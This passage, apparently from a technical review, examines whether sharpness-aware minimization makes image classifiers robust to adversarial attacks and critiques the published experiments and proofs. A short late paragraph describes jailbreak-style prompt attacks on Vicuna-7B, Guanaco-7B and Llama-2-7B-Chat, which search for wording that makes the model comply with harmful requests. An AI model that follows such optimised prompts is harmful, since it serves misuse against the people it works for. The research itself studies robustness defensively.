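| CelebA faces: blond hair, by gender, Gaussian noise | 10.8 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| FairFace faces: gender, by age, Gaussian noise | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| CheXpert X-rays: fluid around the lungs, by gender | 15.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

SAM reduced the disparity between groups in all four tests without using any information about groups, and on the X-rays it did nearly as well as FairSAM. Dai and colleagues nevertheless present SAM as a method that often benefits some groups more than others.

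FairSAM sometimes reduces the disparity between groups but lowers overall accuracy. In the first CelebA test, it raised the disadvantaged group's accuracy on snowy pictures from SAM's 63.8% to 69.8%, and lowered the other group's from 85.0% to 81.8%. Because the other group is larger, overall accuracy on those pictures fell from 79.8% to 78.9%.

Equal losses in accuracy also don't guarantee equal accuracy. On noisy FairFace pictures, the accuracies of the two age groups differed by 6.0 points with ordinary training, 8.4 with SAM and 11.7 with FairSAM. FairSAM had the smallest disparity in that test but the largest accuracy gap, because it had raised clean accuracy much more for the group that was already ahead, and both groups then lost about the same amount to corruption.

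## How often attacks succeed against classifiers trained with SAM alone

On corrupted images, SAM improves accuracy about as much as expected from its higher clean accuracy. Under attack it improves accuracy far more than that, but only when the attacker can change the image very little. The gain is clear at an eighth of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, but there is none at the full budget.

### The main experiment

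Most of the evidence comes from one group. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) published the first results in a workshop paper, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, and all three later took part in the larger study by Zhang and colleagues. In both papers, the classifier was a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. The image-classification figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations below half a point.

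Most tests used a SAM radius between 0.1 and 0.4, and a few used 0.5. Even 0.1 is twice the default of 0.05, so a network trained with SAM only for clean accuracy is probably less protected than the networks tested here.

The workshop paper used only ten-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues ran seven attacks:

- FGSM and ten-step PGD, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255.
- Ten-step PGD, AutoAttack and FAB, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error.
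- StAdv, which warps the picture slightly instead of changing its colours.
- Pixle, which moves pixels around and needs only the network's outputs.

These are the results on CIFAR-10, leaving out FGSM and FAB:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | AutoAttack, $\ell_2$ | StAdv | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5% | 37.9% | 41.5% | 31.7% | 35.2% | 10.0% |
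| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 95.4% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 43.6% | 39.3% | 13.4% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.2$ | 95.5% | 51.3% | 53.4% | 48.1% | 44.2% | 13.2% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4% | 51.2% | 53.5% | 47.8% | 46.1% | 13.7% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 51.8% | 54.9% | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.7% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 26.9% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 84.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |

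Larger radii mostly give higher robust accuracy. However, the gain in clean accuracy falls from 1.0 point at $\rho=0.2$ to 0.2 points at $\rho=0.4$, so the most robust SAM network is not the most accurate on clean data.

The paper reports accuracy for SAM at $\rho=0.3$ under AutoAttack as 47.8% in the main results but 57.8% in a later table that compares SAM with its variants. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. It is close to the result for $\rho=0.2$, and it is below the same network's 53.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD with the same budget, as it should be because AutoAttack is the stronger attack. The later table is also the only source for SAM at $\rho=0.5$ on CIFAR-10 (58.4%), so that figure should be treated with some caution too.

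The paper's opening comparison also overstates SAM's advantage. SAM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 25.4%, which is 22 percentage points above Adam's 3.4%. But SGD, the better of the two ordinary optimisers, reached 11.4% in the same test, so SAM's gain over it is 14 points.

### From robust accuracy to attack success rate

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the attack success rate. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

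$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SGD:}\quad & 1-31.7/94.5 = 66.5\%\\
\text{SAM, }\rho=0.4:\quad & 1-51.8/94.7 = 45.3\%\\
\text{adversarial training, }\ell_2:\quad & 1-84.8/89.2 = 4.9\%.
\end{aligned}$$

Almost all of SAM's gain in robust accuracy comes from greater resistance to the attack. Its robust accuracy was 51.8%, but would have been 31.8% if SAM had only raised clean accuracy and left the attack's success rate at 66.5%. The attack still succeeds on nearly half of the pictures that the SAM network classifies correctly, about nine times as often as against the adversarially trained network.

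The same conversion for the other data sets and networks gives the following picture. Each cell lists SGD, then SAM, then adversarial training.

| Data and network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 94.5 / 94.7 / 89.2 | 31.7 / 51.8 / 84.8 | 66 / 45 / 5 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 76.5 / 78.7 / 64.2 | 11.4 / 25.4 / 57.5 | 85 / 68 / 10 |
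| TinyImageNet | 57.4 / 57.9 / 41.6 | 2.5 / 10.3 / 32.8 | 96 / 82 / 21 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 95.2 / 95.6 / 87.2 | 39.6 / 42.0 / 79.7 | 58 / 56 / 9 |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT (a vision transformer) | 69.2 / 69.4 / 62.2 | 21.3 / 24.2 / 51.9 | 69 / 65 / 17 |

On TinyImageNet, SAM quadruples robust accuracy, but from such a low start that more than four attacks in five still succeed.

The wide network gives the weakest support for SAM, with the attack success rate falling by only 2 points. The radius is part of the reason. The first three rows use $\rho=0.4$, while the last two appear to use $\rho=0.1$, since the PreActResNet-18 figures that Zhang and colleagues print beside them match that radius. But even at $\rho=0.1$, the attack success rate on the smaller PreActResNet-18 fell by 12 points, from 66% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benefit holds across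 architectures. SAM does lower the success rate on every architecture they tested, but by much less on the larger and more accurate network. The transformer reached only 69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below what a well-trained network reaches, so its result is weak evidence about transformers in normal use.

### How quickly the protection fades

The attacks above used an eighth of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget and a quarter of the usual $\ell_2$ budget. An $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR image, changes each colour value by just over half a level on a 256-level scale, a smaller step than an ordinary image file can store.

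Wei and colleagues tested two $\ell_\infty$ budgets on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and doubling the budget removed most of SAM's advantage:

| Training | Robust accuracy, 1/255 | Robust accuracy, 2/255 | Attack success rate, 1/255 | Attack success rate, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 39.6% | 8.9% | 58% | 91% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.1$ | 45.1% | 9.4% | 53% | 90% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.2$ | 48.9% | 10.2% | 49% | 89% |
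| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 56.1% | 15.6% | 41% | 84% |

At $\rho=0.2$ the gain over SGD shrinks from 9.3 points to 1.3. An attack with a budget of 1/255 reduces the SGD network's accuracy to 39.6%. Interpolating between the two budgets, an attacker would need about 1.4/255, less than half a colour level more, to reduce the $\rho=0.4$ network to the same accuracy.

Neither paper attacks a SAM network at 8/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) does, using a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack is 100 steps of targeted PGD, which pushes the classifier towards one particular wrong answer.

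| $\ell_\infty$ budget | SGD | SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 79.1% | not tested |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | not tested |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than attacks that may cause any error, which probably explains why accuracy at 1/255 is so much higher here than in the other two papers. Even so, SAM's advantage is nearly gone at 3/255 and gone at 5/255, and SAM alone gives no protection at the usual budget.

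### Whether weak gradients explain the result

SAM may change how confident a network is, so its gain needs checking against attacks that don't depend on a useful cross-entropy gradient.

The evidence is against weak gradients as the explanation for SAM's lead over SGD. On CIFAR-10, moving from ten-step PGD to AutoAttack at the same $\ell_2$ budget lowers robust accuracy by 9.8 points for the SGD network and 6.8 points for the SAM network at $\rho=0.4$, so SAM's lead grows from 17.1 to 20.1 points. On CIFAR-100 the lead changes little, from 14.8 to 14.0 points. If SAM had merely made the gradients less useful to the attacker, the stronger AutoAttack should have cut the lead sharply.

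PGD also reduces the accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' SAM network to almost zero when the perturbation budget is large enough, which would be unlikely if the network's gradients were useless to the attack. SAM keeps a small lead over SGD under Pixle, an attack that uses no gradients. On CIFAR-10, Pixle succeeds 89% of the time against the network trained with SGD and 85% against the one trained with SAM at $\rho=0.4$.

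*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer attacks, which are built on a substitute network and then used against a different one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, attacks built on SAM-trained substitutes generally transferred better than attacks built on ordinarily trained ones. The paper attributes this partly to SAM networks having input gradients that align well with those of other networks. This is further evidence that the gradients are meaningful, since they help to fool other networks. Better transfer is also a drawback of SAM that tests on the SAM network itself don't show, because publishing such a network gives attackers a better substitute.

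PGD results alone still need to be read with care. For the SGD network on CIFAR-10, the two papers from Wei and Zhang's group report 51.7% and 41.5% under ten-step PGD with the same $\ell_2$ budget. Differences in details such as step size may explain the ten-point gap. The AutoAttack figures are more reliable, but only PGD figures are available for the decline from 1/255 to 2/255.

### Which attacks SAM stops

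Crawford and colleagues also looked at what kind of attack remains. For each network, they trained four copies in the same way from different random starting weights. If an attacked picture also changes the copies' predictions, the attack probably exploits a pattern in the data that all the networks learned. If it changes only the original network's prediction, it exploits a quirk of that network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

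Their measure is

$$J=\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\bar f(x),\,\bar f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{mean JS between clean pictures of the two classes}},$$

where $\bar f$ is the average prediction of the copies and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A value near 1 means that the attack has moved the picture, as far as the copies are concerned, from one class to the other. A value near 0 means that the copies hardly notice.

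At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on the SGD network had $J$ below 0.1, compared with 27.8% for the SAM network. The SGD network got 33.5% of the attacked pictures wrong and the SAM network 20.9%. Multiplying these error rates by the shares above attributes about 21.5 percentage points of SGD's errors and 5.8 of SAM's to quirks, and 12.0 and 15.1 to shared patterns. This estimate is rough because the error rates include pictures that the networks got wrong before the attack, but it suggests that SAM's entire gain comes from having fewer quirks to exploit.

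Crawford and colleagues then measured how large a change has to be before it exploits a shared pattern. On CIFAR-10 the average $\ell_\infty$ size was 0.013, or about 3.3/255, for both SGD and SAM, and 0.051, or 13/255, after adversarial training. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.021 for SGD, 0.019 for SAM and 0.045 for adversarial training. This fits the way SAM's advantage fades as the attack budget grows. Once the budget reaches about 3/255, the attacker no longer needs quirks, and the patterns that SAM networks rely on are as easy to manipulate as those of SGD networks. Crawford and colleagues conclude that networks do not learn more robust features with SAM, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues had argued from a simplified mathematical model.

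The copies of the SAM network were also trained with SAM, and the transfer results suggest that SAM networks resemble other networks more closely than SGD networks do. An attack on a SAM network may therefore carry over to the copies even if it would have counted as a quirk of an SGD network. This could explain why the count for shared patterns rose slightly, but not why the total number of errors fell or why the distance needed to exploit a shared pattern stayed the same.

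### Text classification and segmentation

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attacks replace words in the review, choosing the replacements with either particle swarm optimisation (PSO) or an improved genetic algorithm (IGA). SAM's radius was 0.05.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, PSO | Attack success rate, IGA |
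|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (AdamW optimiser) | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, with PSO examples | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial, with IGA examples | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial, with examples from a third attack, TextFooler | 83.6% | 21.1% | 72.9% |

SAM cut the success rate by about a quarter for the weaker attack and a ninth for the stronger one, with no loss of clean accuracy. It is the only method in the table that clearly helps against both. In Zhang and colleagues' results, adversarial training lowered the success rate in five of the six cases, which doesn't support their claim that it made the classifiers worse at resisting attacks overall. They also used a weak form of adversarial training, which adds examples from an attack to the training set instead of generating new attacks on the model at each step.

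In segmentation, the network labels every pixel, and the score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. On VOC2012, a standard set of photographs, SAM at its best radius raised the clean score from 66.9 to 68.6 and the score under PGD at 1/255 from 37.7 to 40.4. On the smaller Stanford background set, the gains were 0.8 points on clean pictures and 1.4 under attack. The attack on VOC2012 lowered the SAM network's score by 28.2 points and the SGD network's by 29.2, so most of SAM's gain under attack comes from better segmentation in general. Adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 64/255 scored 60.3 on clean VOC2012 pictures and 56.9 under the same attack.

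### SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training

Wei and colleagues propose SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when users can't accept a loss of clean accuracy or a large increase in computation, and Zhang and colleagues repeat the proposal. The usual comparison is between SAM and networks trained to resist attacks at 8/255 or 128/255, with all of them tested at 1/255 or 32/255. This puts adversarial training at a disadvantage, because it loses clean accuracy to protect against stronger attacks than those in the test. On CIFAR-100, raising the $\ell_2$ training budget from 16/255 to 128/255 lowered clean accuracy by 10.1 points, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at about 57.5%.

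Both papers contain the fairer comparison, with networks trained against tiny attacks. Wei and colleagues give these figures under ten-step PGD:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 1/255 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 1/255 | CIFAR-100, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| SAM, $\rho=0.4$ | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% |
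| Adversarial, $\ell_2$, 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% | 74.8% | 52.8% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 16/255 has 0.1 points lower clean accuracy than SGD, which is within the noise. It is 26 points more robust than SAM at 1/255 and 46 points more robust at 2/255. These CIFAR-10 results give little support to the claim that adversarial training necessarily lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, SAM is 3.9 points more accurate on clean images than the mildest adversarial training.

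Adversarial training was also more robust than SAM under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training at 16/255 reached 57.9% robust accuracy and 74.3% clean accuracy, while SAM at $\rho=0.5$ reached 30.1% and 77.8%. SAM at $\rho=0.5$ did slightly better under the Pixle attack, classifying 8.1% of images correctly compared with 5.7% for the adversarially trained network, but both misclassified nearly all the images.

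Which method is better depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures come with an attack at 1/255. A network with clean accuracy $A$ and robust accuracy $R$ then has an overall accuracy of $(1-q)A+qR$. Writing $S$ for SAM and $T$ for adversarial training, adversarial training comes out ahead when

$$q>\frac{A_S-A_T}{(A_S-A_T)+(R_T-R_S)}.$$

Compared with adversarial training at 16/255, SAM at $\rho=0.4$ has a threshold of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% on CIFAR-100. SAM at $\rho=0.2$ has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which raises the threshold there to 2.9%. If the comparison were with the usual 8/255 network instead, the CIFAR-10 threshold would be about 26%, so the case for SAM on that data set depends mostly on the choice of comparison. The thresholds fall further if attackers can use perturbations of 2/255 or more.

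The stronger argument for SAM is that it adds only one gradient computation to each training step, while ten-step PGD adds ten. But a tiny perturbation budget may not need ten steps. Adversarial training with a single FGSM step takes about as much computation as SAM, and the known failure of FGSM training came from experiments with a large perturbation budget. Neither paper trains a network with one-step attacks at 1/255, so it is unclear whether SAM is still the better choice when both methods use the same amount of computation.

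## Why disturbing weights might protect against disturbed inputs, and where the argument stops

SAM never alters images during training, yet networks trained with it resist very small attacks better than networks trained with SGD. The usual explanation is that, in a linear layer, any change to the input has the same effect as some change to the weights. A flat loss barely rises when the weights change a little, so it should barely rise when the image changes a little. This argument works for one linear layer and one image, but real networks and attacks only partly meet its conditions.

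### Rewriting a change to the picture as a change to the weights

Zhang and colleagues set out the idea for a layer that computes $z=Wx$. Changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the output by $W\delta$, and changing the weights by $V$ changes it by $Vx$. The smallest $V$ with the same effect as $\delta$ is

$$V=\frac{(W\delta)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2},\qquad \|V\|=\frac{\|W\delta\|}{\|x\|}\le\|W\|_2\,\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|x\|},$$

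where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input.

The weight changes that correspond to attacks are small. A CIFAR picture with colour values around 0.5 has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.22. If $\|W\|_2$ is 2, the matching weight change has a norm of at most 0.016, well within a SAM radius of 0.1. At 8/255 the norm is at most 0.13, still within the largest radii that Zhang and colleagues used. SAM nevertheless gives no protection at 8/255, so the argument must fail for a reason other than the size of the disturbance.

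If $W$ is the first layer, the rewriting still works in a nonlinear network, because the later layers receive the same numbers either way. But image classifiers usually begin with a convolution, which applies the same few weights all over the picture. A first layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 1,728 weights and, on a CIFAR picture, 65,536 outputs, so changing the weights usually can't reproduce the effect of an arbitrary change to the picture. The rewriting is exact again in a later, fully connected layer, but the nonlinear layers before it may have greatly enlarged the attacker's change.

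A bigger problem is that an attacker gets a separate $V$ for every picture, whereas SAM uses one disturbance, chosen to raise the average loss of a whole group. In a group of 32, a weight change that raises the loss on one picture by 3.2 and leaves the others alone raises the average by only 0.1. A loss that is flat for the group can therefore be steep for some pictures in it. Zhang and colleagues write SAM's objective with a separate disturbance for each picture, which hides this difference. Their version corresponds to m-SAM with $m=1$, a stricter method than the one most people run.

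SAM also reduces sharpness without eliminating it. In measurements by Müller and colleagues, it lowered worst-case adaptive sharpness by about a third, so many harmful weight changes remained within the radius.

### What flatness guarantees about the input gradient

For very small changes, the same argument gives an exact inequality. Let $f$ be an output of the network and $J$ its derivative with respect to $Wx$. Then $\nabla_xf=W^\top J$ and $\nabla_Wf=Jx^\top$, so

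$$\|\nabla_x f\|\le\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|.$$

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) calls this the "linear stability trick". *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the same structure to connect flatness with the input gradient. Suppose that the network fits all $n$ training examples exactly and that the loss is half the squared error. The trace of the Hessian $H$ then equals the average of $\|\nabla_wf\|^2$ over the examples, which gives

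$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_xf(x_i)\|^2\le\frac{\|W\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H).$$

At a flat minimum, the input gradients at the training examples are therefore small on average. The 2021 work also extends the bound to inputs near those examples.

The bound depends on both the flatness and the size of the first layer. The layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues described changes both without affecting the input gradients. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) therefore chooses one representative from each family of weights that compute the same function and measures flatness there. With this choice, flatness again limits the average input sensitivity, provided that the first layer's gradient is no larger than a constant multiple of the gradient measured in this way.

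A small input gradient still doesn't guarantee robustness. To change the prediction, an attacker must erase the correct class's lead in score over its nearest rival. The size of the input change needed is roughly the lead divided by the length of the lead's gradient. Halving all the scores halves both the lead and its gradient, so the same attacks succeed even though the gradient is smaller. Squared error with an exact fit rules out this rescaling because the labels fix the scores, but cross-entropy sets no target for them, and nearly all the networks in the experiments on SAM use it.

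### One robust feature and many weak ones

Zhang and colleagues also offer a small model in which they can compare standard training, adversarial training and SAM by formula. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It is robust because the model assumes that a small attack can't change it. Each of the other $n$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small, so it is a weak predictor of the label on its own. These features predict the label well when combined, but an attacker can shift all of them at once.

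The classifier is the sign of $w_1x_1+\dots+w_{n+1}x_{n+1}$. Its robust feature weight is

$$W_R=\frac{w_1}{w_2+\dots+w_{n+1}}.$$

The weak features are interchangeable, so the best classifier weights them equally, and the proofs set each of those weights to 1. That leaves only $w_1$ to choose. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, clean accuracy is

$$u(w_1)=p\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\eta n+w_1}{\sqrt n}\Big)+(1-p)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\eta n-w_1}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

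Setting the derivative to zero gives the result of standard training:

$$W_R^*=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n\eta}.$$

An attack with budget $\epsilon<\eta$ lowers the mean of every weak feature from $\eta$ to $\eta-\epsilon$. Adversarial training therefore solves the same problem with a smaller mean:

$$W_R^{AT}=\frac{\ln p-\ln(1-p)}{2n(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that robust accuracy rises with $W_R$ until it reaches this value.

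For SAM, they maximise the lowest accuracy within a distance $\rho$ of $w_1$. The accuracy curve is a lopsided hill, falling faster when $w_1$ is too small than when it is too large. The safest position is therefore slightly to the right of the peak, where a step of length $\rho$ to either side costs the same. This gives SAM a larger robust feature weight than standard training, and for small radii the published estimate is

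$$W_R^{SAM}\approx W_R^*\Big(1+\tfrac23\rho^2\Big).$$

Take $p=0.9$, $n=100$ and $\eta=0.1$, with $\epsilon=0.05$ for adversarial training and $\rho=0.05$ for SAM. The formulas above give these results:

| Training | $w_1$ | $W_R$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, $\epsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.99 | 0.110 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| SAM | 11.00 | 0.110 | 93.0% | 87.8% |
| Adversarial | 21.97 | 0.220 | 91.1% | 90.1% |

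Adversarial training doubles the weight on the robust feature, which raises accuracy under attack by 2.3 points and lowers accuracy on clean data by 1.9. SAM increases the weight by 0.17%, which raises accuracy under attack by about a hundredth of a point.

Zhang and colleagues also work out when the two methods reach the same $W_R$:

$$2+\frac{3}{\rho^2}\approx\frac{2\eta}{\epsilon}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 4, so SAM would need a radius of about 1.22. The estimate assumes a small radius, so it can't be trusted at that size.

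The published estimate is also too generous to SAM. Partway through, the proof drops a factor of $1/(2n)$ from the exponent of the normal density. With the factor restored, the result is

$$W_R^{SAM}\approx W_R^*\Big(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3n}\Big).$$

For $n=100$ this makes SAM's gain 200 times smaller, about 0.0008%. Solving $u(w_1-\rho)=u(w_1+\rho)$ numerically shows that SAM would need a radius of about 18 to match adversarial training, and that radius is larger than $w_1$ under standard training.

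The model therefore gives a reason for SAM to improve robustness, but its formulas don't predict an improvement as large as the one on CIFAR-10, where SAM cut AutoAttack's success rate from 66% to 45% at a small budget. The proof also disturbs only $w_1$, while SAM disturbs every weight. In the model, standard training already reaches the best possible clean accuracy, so SAM can only lower it, but real networks usually gain clean accuracy from SAM. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to deeper networks, though they expect its main lesson to hold. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues count against that expectation, since SAM networks were no harder than SGD networks to fool through the patterns that networks share.

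### A bound on the loss under attack

Walter and colleagues take on the nonlinear case by splitting the network in two. The earlier layers turn a picture into features $\phi(x)$, and the last layer, with weights $w$, turns the features into scores. Their argument has four steps:

1. Assume that a change of length $d$ to the picture moves the features by at most $Ld$. The constant $L$, the Lipschitz constant, covers everything the nonlinear layers do.
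2. Assume that the features have length at least $r$. The change in the features, as a fraction $\Delta$ of their length, is then at most $Ld/r$.
3. Write the new features as $\phi(x)+\Delta A\phi(x)$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection. The last layer is linear, so the new scores are $(w+\Delta wA)\phi(x)$, which is what a change of $\Delta wA$ to the last layer would have produced.
4. Expand the loss in powers of $\Delta$ and bound each term.

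The result for a network at a minimum is

$$\text{rise in loss}\le\frac{d^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{d^3}{24r^3}\,km\,L^6 .$$

Here $\kappa$ is relative sharpness (the squared norm of the last layer times the trace of its Hessian), $k$ is the number of classes, and $m$ is the number of features. The bound assumes images scaled to a norm of at most 1.

Suppose that we want the loss to rise by no more than $\tau$. While $\kappa$ is large, the first term dominates, and the guaranteed radius is about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\tau/\kappa}$. Halving the sharpness then extends it by about 41%. The second term doesn't contain $\kappa$ at all, however. As sharpness goes to zero, only the first term disappears, and the radius levels off at

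$$d=\frac{r}{L^2}\Big(\frac{24\tau}{km}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and 10 classes. If its loss starts near zero, keeping the rise below $\log2\approx0.69$ rules out an error because the correct class keeps a probability above one half. The limit is then about $0.15\,r/L^2$. Without bias terms, the feature norm can't exceed $L$, so even a perfectly flat network has a guaranteed radius of at most $0.15/L$. With $L=100$, that is 0.15% of the largest allowed image norm. Walter and colleagues note that $L$ is large for most realistic networks and don't intend the bound as a practical guarantee.

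The bound also omits the expansion's first-order term, $\Delta\|w\|\|\nabla_w\ell\|$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the picture. Walter and colleagues drop it because the gradient is zero at a minimum. The average gradient over the training set is zero there, but the gradient for a single picture seldom is. Let $q$ be the total probability that the network gives to wrong classes, and let $a=\Delta\|w\|\|\phi\|$. When $q$ is small, the first-order term is about $qa$ and the sharpness term about $qa^2$, so the first-order term is the larger one for the smallest attacks, where $a$ is below 1.

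The last term is also missing a factor. The weight change has length $\Delta\|w\|$, so the third-order term should contain $\|w\|^3$, just as $\kappa$ contains $\|w\|^2$. Restoring the factor divides the levelling-off radius by $\|w\|$, so flattening a network by enlarging its last layer would eventually shrink the guaranteed radius.

### Changing flatness without retraining

Walter and colleagues tested the theory by multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant $s$, which changes the flatness but not the predicted class. They used ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $s$ between 0.25 and 50.

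Walter and colleagues began with a very weak attack, 25 steps of PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.025, a fifth of the small budget in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The unscaled ResNet-18 kept 90.33% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack. They then tracked each rescaled network's loss along the attack path. The typical rise in loss shrank towards zero as $s$ increased. At $s=0.5$ the loss climbed from the first step, while at $s=50$ it stayed almost constant for a stretch and then rose sharply. They call the flat stretch a basin.

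A two-class example explains the shape. If the correct class leads by $t$, the loss after scaling is $\log(1+e^{-st})$:

| Lead $t$ before scaling | Loss, $s=1$ | Loss, $s=50$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | 5.01 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 50.00 |

At $s=50$ the loss is close to zero almost everywhere on the correct side of the decision boundary and rises steeply on the other side, so the edge of the basin is essentially the decision boundary. Scaling the last layer doesn't move this boundary, so an attacker has to move the input exactly as far as before to cross it.

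Within a single network, images with lower sharpness had wider basins. The correlation was strong on CIFAR-10 and weaker on CIFAR-100. A correlation is expected because sharpness is low where the network is confident, and confident predictions tend to lie further from the decision boundary.

The same scaling trick shows that flatness can badly mislead an evaluation. Under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the unscaled ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 0%. At $s=100$, its measured robust accuracy was 93%, the same as its clean accuracy. But adversarial images made for the unscaled network fooled the scaled ones every time. Scaling had only flattened the loss so much that PGD had no usable gradient.

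Comparing networks also shows that one can be far more robust than another without being any flatter by this measure, in part because adversarial training makes networks less confident. Walter and colleagues repeated the basin experiment on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, using an attack with 20 times the budget. The basins were about 20 times wider, but the curvature was similar, for example 1.0 against 0.6 for the ordinary network. They also cite Kanai and colleagues (2023), who found that making a network smooth in its inputs often makes the loss less flat in the weights. If so, the supposed duality fails in that direction too.

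### Sharpness along the path of an attack

Flatness at a clean image also does not show how the network behaves beyond the decision boundary. Walter and colleagues attacked their networks with ten steps of PGD at 8/255 and measured relative sharpness at every step. Sharpness rose at first, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept climbing. The attacked images ended up in very flat regions where the network was confidently wrong.

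The closed form of relative sharpness predicts this rise and fall in sharpness during an attack. Its confidence factor is small when the model is confident, whether the answer is right or wrong. With two classes, the factor is greatest at the decision boundary, where both probabilities are one half. An attack crosses this boundary as it moves the model from a confident correct answer to a confident wrong one.

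*The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that on CIFAR-10 sharpness peaked at around the third attack step for all four architectures. On CIFAR-100, where the networks are less confident, clean images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack still ended in a flat one. A single step, as in FGSM, often stopped near the peak, which fits FGSM's reputation as a weak attack.

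Adversarial training moved the flat regions where the network misclassifies further from the clean inputs but didn't remove them. The 2024 study trained a WideResNet-28-4 against perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. An attack at 12/255 passed the peak in sharpness later in networks trained at up to 5/255 than in an ordinary network, and it stayed in sharp regions throughout in networks trained above 5/255. A stronger attack, with 50 steps at 24/255, reached flat regions in these networks too.

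The pattern was weaker in three language models under attacks that search for wording to make the model comply with a harmful request. For Vicuna-7B the average path became sharper and then slowly flatter, for Guanaco-7B the effect was less pronounced, and for Llama-2-7B-Chat the prompts stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Some individual attacks on each model showed the full rise and fall in sharpness. The attacks may have been too weak to reach flatter regions, since they change discrete words and can't take arbitrarily small steps.

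A simple threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from adversarial ones with about 92% accuracy on a WideResNet-28-4. Walter and colleagues present this result as preliminary. They did not test the threshold against an attacker who knows about it and could stop the attack where sharpness matches that of a clean image.

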